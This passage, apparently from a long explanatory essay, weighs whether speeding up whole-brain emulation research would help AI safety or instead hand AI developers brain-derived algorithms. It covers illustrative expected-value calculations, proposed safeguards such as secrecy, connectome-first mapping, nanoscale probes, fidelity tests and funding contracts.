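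The post compares this with AI safety research. In the author's view, some of that research sped up AI, while researchers who avoided the ideas behind powerful AI did not learn how to make it safe. The comparison is imperfect because an emulation project can check its model against a human brain, at least in part, whereas AI researchers have no working example of a safe superintelligence to copy.

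### The author's exceptions

The post's author says these views are recent, claims no expertise in neuroscience, and has not searched hard for an emulation plan that would avoid the problem. The author also acknowledges several situations in which the advice would be wrong.

One objection to this advice is that the period with only partial emulations may be shorter than it appears. If emulation turned out to be fairly easy, or if a direct route skipped the partial models, the project could be worth its risks. AI developers might also find partial emulations harder to use than the author expects. The fly studies leave this open, since real wiring did not consistently outperform random wiring.

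Another exception is research that does not try to work out how brains learn. The author is slightly inclined to believe that mapping connections is helpful on balance, but is unsure because a map either fails to lead to a powerful emulation, and so does little good, or does lead to one and makes powerful partial models possible along the way. A model of the brain's fast electrical activity, without learning, might also be both easy to make and useful, though elsewhere the author doubts that it would improve on modern AI.

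The third exception would apply if Flourish or a similar group had already discovered the brain's most dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project could then reveal little that was both new and dangerous. It might also be closer to success, since the hardest science would be done, so a race to finish a human emulation could make sense.

### An example with invented numbers

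The last exception matters more than its place in the post suggests. Say that finishing a faithful emulation is worth +100 to the world, stalling midway is worth −20 and achieving nothing is worth 0. A funder is considering a push with a 5% chance of finishing and a 50% chance of stalling. Its expected value is

0.05 × 100 − 0.50 × 20 = −5

This seems to be a reason to refuse. But the calculation blames the push for every stall, including those that would have happened without it. If other developers would reach the middle with 45% probability anyway, and would not go on to finish, the expected value of doing nothing is

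−0.45 × 20 = −9

With the push, the expected value is still −5, so the push improves it by 4. The push adds a 5% chance of finishing and raises the chance of being stuck in the middle by only five percentage points, from 45% to 50%. If the other numbers stay the same, the push is worthwhile once others have more than a 25% chance of getting there by themselves.

The result depends heavily on the chance of finishing. If that were 1% instead of 5%, the push would gain 1 from its successes and lose 1 from its extra stalls, so the funder would have no reason to prefer either choice. The neuroscientists who expect a human emulation around 2125 might think even 1% is too high for a project meant to beat conventional AI.

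A push could also make the middle worse. The post warns that a determined and talented team might get surprisingly far without finishing, and that its results would then help companies such as Flourish even if those companies were already working on the same problem. Suppose a stall costs 30 rather than 20 when the push has contributed to it. The expected value with the push becomes

0.05 × 100 − 0.50 × 30 = −10

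This is slightly worse than the −9 from doing nothing. The example also leaves out timing. If others would reach the middle in 15 years and the push got everyone there in five, there would be ten fewer years to prepare, which is the loss that concerned the 2011 group.

Whether to speed up the research depends on what others will do, and the evidence on that is mixed. Flourish has plenty of money, but its founders don't yet know how to build what they want. A funder also has a reason to overestimate others' progress, because that makes its own project look harmless. Two funders could each go ahead because they expect the other to produce unfaithful emulations anyway, when neither would have done so alone.

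### The hope behind the 2023 and 2024 workshops

Supporters of acceleration start from the same concern about unsafe AI. Foresight Institute's report on the 2023 workshop described emulation as software intelligence that would be aligned with human values simply by being based on human brains. If a concerted effort could make emulation arrive sooner, such minds might reduce the danger from other AI. This is an example of differential technology development, or trying to change the order in which technologies arrive instead of stopping any of them. A page for a second workshop, Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), repeats this hope and extends it to brain-computer interfaces.

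The 2023 report says the strategy depends on three conditions: powerful AI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the acceleration must not introduce other risks or ethical problems. According to the 2011 group and the 2026 post, the third condition would fail. Foresight Institute reports a concern that the necessary neuroscience might improve AI without making it safer, but says there was no consensus on this.

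The first condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2023. Even then, Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher who spoke at the workshop, had cut an estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. The 2026 memo forecasts that a human emulation will arrive after human-level AI, even if that AI does the research, so an effort to speed up emulation would have to be extraordinarily successful for emulation to come first.

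### Running researchers faster

The most specific proposal at the workshop came from David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who was then a researcher at Oxford. He described it as the first concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of the plan between Dalrymple, Sandberg, Thiergart and a host, explains its appeal. People who want AI to go well usually try to slow AI down or make safety research more productive. Uploading offers a third option of running the safety researchers themselves faster.

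Dalrymple's plan relies on an argument about which parts of the brain a scan must record. People react quickly, so neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so every other signal must be electrical. Electrical signals in the brain depend on voltage differences across cell membranes. A scan therefore needs to record the membranes, the synapses and the proteins that control them, but can leave out most of the cell's slower machinery.

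The gel method would enlarge a human brain to about 1.9 cubic metres. At the speed of the microscopes Dalrymple had in mind, imaging it would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds. There are about 3 × 10⁸ seconds in ten years, so finishing in that time would require

1.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 600,000 microscopes

At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion. Powerful X-ray machines called synchrotrons might do the imaging for around $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few kinds of protein, so they would be enough only if researchers could infer the proteins from the shapes of the cells. Dalrymple estimated about a 70% chance that these proteins would delay the project.

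Sandberg was more worried about the research process. A team has to compare its simulation with living tissue, find out why they differ and try again. With enough adjustable settings, the team could make a bad model fit the data very well and have no clear idea what to investigate next. Thiergart doubted that success with small pieces of tissue would carry over to a whole brain, because some processes may involve many regions at once.

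The host raised the shortcut of training a large AI model to predict brain activity as language models predict text. Thiergart thought this might be feasible with enough high-quality recordings, but feared the result would be powerful and not necessarily aligned. Dalrymple agreed that such a model might behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it was trained on. Both supporters and critics of the research therefore recognise that a rushed project could turn to less faithful methods.

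The host recalled Dalrymple saying that the plan's upload might resemble the patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery, because the simulation would not reproduce plasticity. Such a plan would largely avoid the main danger described in the 2026 post, since researchers would not have to discover how brains learn, but it would also lose much of its value. One commenter on the discussion objected that the abilities people care about take more than five minutes of thought, not three seconds.

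The discussion did not settle the main question behind the 2011 advice, which was whether uploading and neuromorphic AI would require the same technology. The host suggested that short timelines may have made the question moot. If conventional AI is about to arrive anyway, any help it gets from brain research can hardly make things worse. But an emulation that takes until 2040 would also arrive too late to help.

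A long halt to AI development would change both the benefits and the risks of speeding up emulation research. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed uploading among the technologies that humanity might develop if it first agreed worldwide to prevent powerful AI. Emulation would then have time to arrive, but neuromorphic AI would be more dangerous than it is today because it might be the first powerful AI developed despite the halt.

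### Copying a brain without understanding it

Much of the disagreement is about whether an emulation project would reveal how brains think. Koene opened the Carboncopies Foundation's 2019 workshop by raising the possibility that it would, and that the discovery might lead to a superintelligent AI that nobody would otherwise have built. Wiley reports that Koene and Sandberg later concluded this would not necessarily happen. Another speaker, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, considered emulation a terrible way to develop a self-improving AI and thought an engineered system would do better.

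In the 2023 essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes describes the ideal result as a file that perfectly simulates one intelligent and kind adult but is impossible to interpret. Changing parts of it at random would mostly break it. Its owners could run many fast copies of that person and let them take their time over building safe AI, but could do nothing else with it. Such a file would be hard to alter or extract useful algorithms from, so it would remove many of the incentives that make partial emulations dangerous.

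In the essay, Byrnes doubts that anyone can make such a file without first working out how the brain works. The 2026 post adds that people who argue emulation is easier than it looks usually propose ways to save effort, such as filling gaps by training or reusing one good model of a neuron throughout the brain. Each of these departs from pure copying and produces something an AI developer could also use. Even a team that only copied would have to develop tools that can copy a whole brain, and those tools could also copy a small piece of cortex.

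## Can a faithful emulation be reached before the partial ones are used?

An emulation project would have to finish before anyone else could exploit its partial models, tools and findings to avoid the harm its critics fear. Supporters have suggested copying a brain without working out how it thinks, keeping the project secret, mapping the wiring before studying learning, and choosing tools that help emulation more than its rivals. Each plan could delay the use of partial models, but none reliably prevents it. Legal standards might also help, though the proposals so far mostly concern finished emulations.

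### Copying without understanding

Hanson believes that engineers could copy a brain they cannot explain. When the journalist Horgan asked him how, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson replied that engineers only need to know how each type of cell processes signals, and that they have already made working replacements for eyes and ears. In *The Age of Em* he adds that evolution made the brain's signalling robust, so the few physical quantities that carry signals should be largely isolated from everything else in a cell, and engineers could ignore the rest.

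In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes contrasts the program that would result from copying a brain with the one that would result from understanding how it works. The first would be an enormous list, with each entry giving one neuron's properties and the neurons it connects to. The second would look like a complicated machine-learning project, with readable learning algorithms and labels such as "value function", loaded with one person's memories and desires. The second program's owner could give the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace the person's innate drives with a drive to maximise a share price, while the owner of the list would not know how to begin making such changes.

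Byrnes would therefore prefer the list, but doubts that anyone could get it to work. One example is the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin when a mother nurses. They fire together every few minutes, and each pulse of hormone makes the milk flow. Physiologists knew exactly what they wanted to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to study, but building a model in which individual neurons produced the pulses still took decades. Part of the answer was that the cells release oxytocin from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A team that only copied might not know that the pulses should happen, so it would not notice that they were missing.

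Some neurons also respond to events from hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In one brain region, a new taste sets off two molecular processes that start 15 to 30 minutes later, one ending after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who recorded only the previous few seconds of input could find that the same neuron gave different responses for no apparent reason. Recording only whether an event occurred in each of the previous eight hours would give 2⁸ = 256 possible histories to test for one type of neuron under one set of conditions.

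Copying the brain is also less of a shortcut if it has many kinds of component. Byrnes points to junctions in the thalamus that link three neurons instead of two, where one of those neurons sends its output through a dendrite. Many receptors set off chains of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, including its rules for learning. Byrnes suspects that cataloguing these parts would take about as much work as understanding the circuits they form. Byrnes argues that there can't be more than a few thousand distinct circuits to understand, because only about 20,000 genes code for the proteins that build the whole body.

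These examples don't prove that copying would fail. Byrnes admits that nobody would miss taste aversion in an upload, but presents it as a sign of other slow processes that might matter for thinking. The fruit fly model from Berkeley shows that copying can partly work, but it covered only fast responses, and most of Byrnes's examples concern slow ones. Copying may therefore be good enough to run a model for a minute but not for a day.

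A copying project would also make partial models even if nobody wanted them, because each round of testing and correction leaves the researchers with a somewhat better model.

### One closed project

If partial models are unavoidable, one large, well-funded team could do all the dangerous research in private and release nothing until it has a faithful emulation. If it failed, it would destroy what it had.

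The team would have to keep its secrets for a long time. On Schons's optimistic dates, a first human emulation is about 20 years away. Suppose that 300 people work on the project throughout, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of passing on something important. The chance that nobody does so is

0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If the yearly risk is one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The figures are invented, but they show how hard the plan would be to carry out even with very reliable staff. A project that needed thousands of microscopes and tens of thousands of chips would also be hard to hide from its suppliers, and a rival who found out only that the project existed would know that somebody thought emulation was worth the money.

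Byrnes is also doubtful about secrecy. If researchers reach emulation by working out how the brain thinks, Byrnes expects them to have uploads to themselves for a couple of years at most before somebody else builds an AI on the same principles. Checking that the emulation's values were stable could use up most or all of that time.

Secrecy also makes scientific mistakes harder to catch. Eon built its fly largely from models that other groups had published, and outsiders then found weaknesses in how it presented the result. A closed team could still use published work, but outsiders could not point out its mistakes. The team would also have to guard against theft. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing power is easy to steal. A stolen emulation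 can run on stolen computers, so the danger remains even if no employee leaks anything.

The promise to release nothing may not last either. By the time the team has a useful partial model, it has already paid to develop it, so almost any sale would be profit. Even if the founders refuse to sell, their successors or creditors might. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for the whole project in advance and keeping legal ownership of the models, but then the funder would face the same temptation.

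### Mapping the wiring first

Under a third plan, researchers would expect some results to become public and would try to produce the safest ones first. They would map a complete human brain and leave the rules of learning until last. Byrnes supports starting with the map, whether or not uploading can later be done without understanding the brain. Both routes begin with a human connectome, which Byrnes considers the slow and expensive part.

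Byrnes argues for a wiring map on safety grounds, because it would reveal little about how the cortex learns but a good deal about the innate drives, whose circuits lie in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists have mostly studied these circuits when they are relevant to a disease, as the hunger circuits are to obesity, while researchers who are good at algorithms have concentrated on the cortex. If that continues, developers who wanted to make a brain-like AI compassionate would not know how.

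Mapping first could also bring the dates of emulation and neuromorphic AI closer together. If somebody discovered the cortex's learning rules before anyone had scanned a human brain, AI developers could use the rules at once, while an emulation project would still need years of microscopy and tracing. Byrnes thinks the two might arrive at almost the same time if the complete map already existed. Eckersley and Sandberg reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer because the initial population of emulations would be larger, though they call this prediction weak and dependent on the scenario.

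In *Bad Emulation Advance*, a blog post about a very large brain simulation, Hanson explains that emulation needs enough computing power, good enough scanning and good enough models of brain cells. He would prefer computing power to be ready last, because the first emulations would then be expensive and would take over jobs slowly as chips became cheaper. Many firms make chips, so no single owner would be likely to get far ahead. Scanning also improves fairly gradually. He thinks it would be worst for the cell models to be ready last, because a sudden insight could complete them and bring emulation into a world that did not expect it.

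If the brain's wiring is mapped before its cells are modelled, an emulation could run soon after the cell models are finished. That would serve Byrnes's aim of leaving little time between understanding the brain and running an emulation, since somebody could build neuromorphic AI in the meantime. But it would work against Hanson's aim, which is for emulations to spread slowly so that people can adapt. High running costs would reduce this conflict if the brain were understood soon, because at $40,000 an hour nobody could afford many copies. This is also why Eckersley and Sandberg think that emulation would broadly be safer sooner, while processors are slower.

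The main objection to mapping the brain's wiring first is that a model without learning rules would improve little on modern AI. To do better, the project would have to study learning, and AI developers could use its findings. Byrnes also concedes that engineers might replace the last unknown parts of the brain with artificial ones. That would be enough for a brain-like AI but not for a faithful copy, so neuromorphic AI could still arrive before a faithful emulation, even if the wiring map were complete.

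People would also use the maps before the learning rules were ready. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman expect AI to turn wiring data into sophisticated simulations and predictive models of circuits, and to find traces of psychiatric disease in the wiring. They regard this as progress, and much of it would be, but it also means that more people would be skilled at turning maps into working models. New methods are also making the maps easier to produce. Schons describes an E11 Bio technique that makes each neuron light up in its own colour, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart.

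The timetable is also uncertain. Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for a human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer from a Princeton brain-mapping lab replied that even mapping a whole mouse brain within about a decade was somewhat optimistic.

### Tools that favour emulation

A funder could pay for a tool that an emulation needs but neuromorphic AI doesn't, instead of controlling the order of discoveries. Eth proposes nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to observe the inside of a synapse in a living brain. No existing method can do this across a large circuit. Electrodes attached to single cells, for example, can record from only a few cells at a time.

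According to Eth, a faithful copy needs such probes because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, while designers of neuromorphic AI could probably do without them. Eth would therefore speed up development of the probes rather than try to slow neuroscience. Far fewer people work on probes than in neuroscience, so each additional researcher makes more difference. Trying to persuade neuroscientists to slow down could also provoke a backlash and leave the field to the least cautious.

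Eth acknowledges that the probes would also help neuromorphic AI arrive before conventional AI. He argues that they could still make a neuromorphic-first outcome less likely, because emulation and neuromorphic AI depend on similar research and should arrive close together, while conventional AI is more likely to arrive at a quite different time. A speedup of a few years is therefore more likely to change whether emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI than whether neuromorphic AI arrives before conventional AI.

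This argument only works if conventional AI is behind. Suppose that emulation is expected two years after neuromorphic AI, that conventional AI is expected 15 years before or after it, and that each of these gaps is independently uncertain, with a standard deviation of ten years. Suppose also that probes speed up emulation by two years relative to neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI by two years relative to conventional AI. The chance that neuromorphic AI comes first is then:

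| Conventional AI is expected | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years after neuromorphic AI | 54% | 48% |
| 15 years before neuromorphic AI | 3.9% | 4.8% |

In the first row, the probes help in the way Eth hoped. In the second, conventional AI usually wins either way, and the probes slightly increase the chance that neuromorphic AI beats it. The probes might still be worth having because they also slightly increase emulation's chance, but the argument about close races no longer supports them. The forecasts of 2026 make the second case much more likely.

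Researchers also disagree about the technical case. Sandberg and Bostrom thought destructive scanning and experiments on neurons in dishes could together supply the necessary data without nanotechnology. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of every cell in a human brain to remain out of reach, probably for ever, for physical and ethical reasons. If probes did work, they would produce large amounts of data on learning in living brains. Branwen wanted recordings of living brains for training AI, and learning is the subject that most worries critics of emulation. Designers of neuromorphic AI would certainly use the data, though they may not need the probes.

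Eth also considers faster computers, which favour emulation over neuromorphic AI because an emulation has to simulate more detail. But faster computers would also allow the first advanced AI of any kind to be more powerful or more numerous, which would make several bad outcomes worse.

### Tests of fidelity

Even if partial models are built, governments could control how companies sell them. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a standard set of tests, supported by legal and ethical rules on the minimum acceptable fidelity. Linssen and Koene work for the Carboncopies Foundation, and they assume for the sake of argument that emulation will succeed.

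Some of the tests would measure how often the model's neurons fire, how regular the intervals are, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose shortcuts in the software. For example, a simulation advances in small time steps, and halving the step roughly doubles the computation, so a provider has a reason to use longer steps. If the steps are too long, neurons begin to fire in unison when they should not.

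Other tests would examine the emulated person with methods psychologists already use. The N-back test measures working memory by having people watch a series of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one a set number of places earlier. The Stroop test measures control of attention by having people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Linssen and Koene would also test language, planning, movement and social understanding, and ask about personal memories and the person's profession.

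An emulation should match the original person's results, not beat them. Someone with dyslexia should still have it as an emulation. Suppose a person scores 70 for attention, 40 for arithmetic and 85 for memory. An emulation that scored 90 on all three would be off by 25 points on average, while one that scored 65, 45 and 80 would be off by only 5. The second is more faithful, though most employers would pay more for the first.

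Linssen and Koene say that a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient to show that an emulation is faithful. There is no agreement on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough. They suggest giving the first tests straight after the upload, because life without a biological body may change someone's personality for reasons unrelated to errors in the model. But mistakes in the learning rules might not show for days or weeks. Later tests could catch the change but could not easily show whether it came from a bad model or from the experience of being uploaded.

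A developer could also train its model on the tests. The walking worm-fly hybrid showed how convincing a trained imitation can be, so examiners would need to keep some tests secret and compare the model's internal activity with the original brain's. A generic emulation has no original, so examiners could only compare it with typical people.

### Competition between providers

Linssen and Koene expect several companies to run emulations and offer them at different prices. Customers might choose how much biological detail they wanted, how fast the emulation ran and how often the company made backups. While the emulation was running, a provider could replace all the neurons of one type with simpler versions, one brain region at a time, and change them back when it needed more detail.

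The paper suggests that competition to offer the highest fidelity at the lowest price could make good emulations cheaper. But it also warns that people who can afford only the cheaper versions might live with impairments, or with mental disorders that do not occur in nature. Customers might be unable to leave a bad provider if their emulation ran only on that provider's hardware. The paper therefore treats partial fidelity as a permanent feature of the market, in which even a company that had finished a faithful emulation would still have a reason to sell worse ones.

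Linssen and Koene suggest limiting the damage through minimum standards similar to human rights laws, and through clear liability when a defective upload or a long period at low fidelity harms the emulated person. They also suggest that emulated people could own the hardware they run on, as people own their bodies. This would remove much of an employer's power to alter, copy or restart a worker. It would also make emulated workers, including faithful ones, less profitable, so investors would have less reason to fund them.

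In March 2025, Linssen and Koene wrote that an overarching legal and ethical framework was still needed. Even if a legislature adopted all their proposals, the rules would apply only to products sold as emulated people. A company that took a learning algorithm from the cortex and used it in an AI model would have no person to test and no original to compare it with. Fidelity standards would therefore not cover this use, which is the one that critics of emulation research worry about most.

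### Which measures would change a developer's decision?

Some of these measures only forbid using a partial model, while others change what a developer can earn by finishing a faithful one. The table compares them, along with a prize for finishing and public research on learning.

| Measure | Effect on using a partial model | Effect on finishing a faithful one |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Forbids it while everyone complies | Removes income that could pay for the work |
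| Minimum fidelity for emulated people | Forbids some sales | No direct reward |
| Liability for harm | Makes it less profitable | No direct reward |
| Published test results | Lowers the price of poor copies | Lets good copies sell for more |
| Prize for passing long, partly secret tests | None | Raises the reward |
| Public research on learning rules | Makes better partial models possible | Lowers the cost |

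Bans alone leave a developer with the same incentives to stop early, so they work only as well as they are enforced. Liability changes those incentives, but it may only push the developer back to a smaller model. Published test results would help only with buyers who care about fidelity, such as bereaved families.

A funder could act without waiting for a law by paying in stages, requiring independent tests before each payment, and forbidding the sale or licensing of anything produced before the last stage. This would combine a ban with a reward, provided the final payment was worth more than the sales the developer gave up. In the earlier example with invented costs, that payment would have to exceed $7 billion. The contract would bind only the developer that signed it, and a rival could still use any results that became public.

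Public research on learning rules creates the hardest choice, because publishing findings that make a faithful emulation cheaper would also give them to every AI developer. If the laboratories kept their results secret, each emulation company would have to pay for the same research again or do without it.
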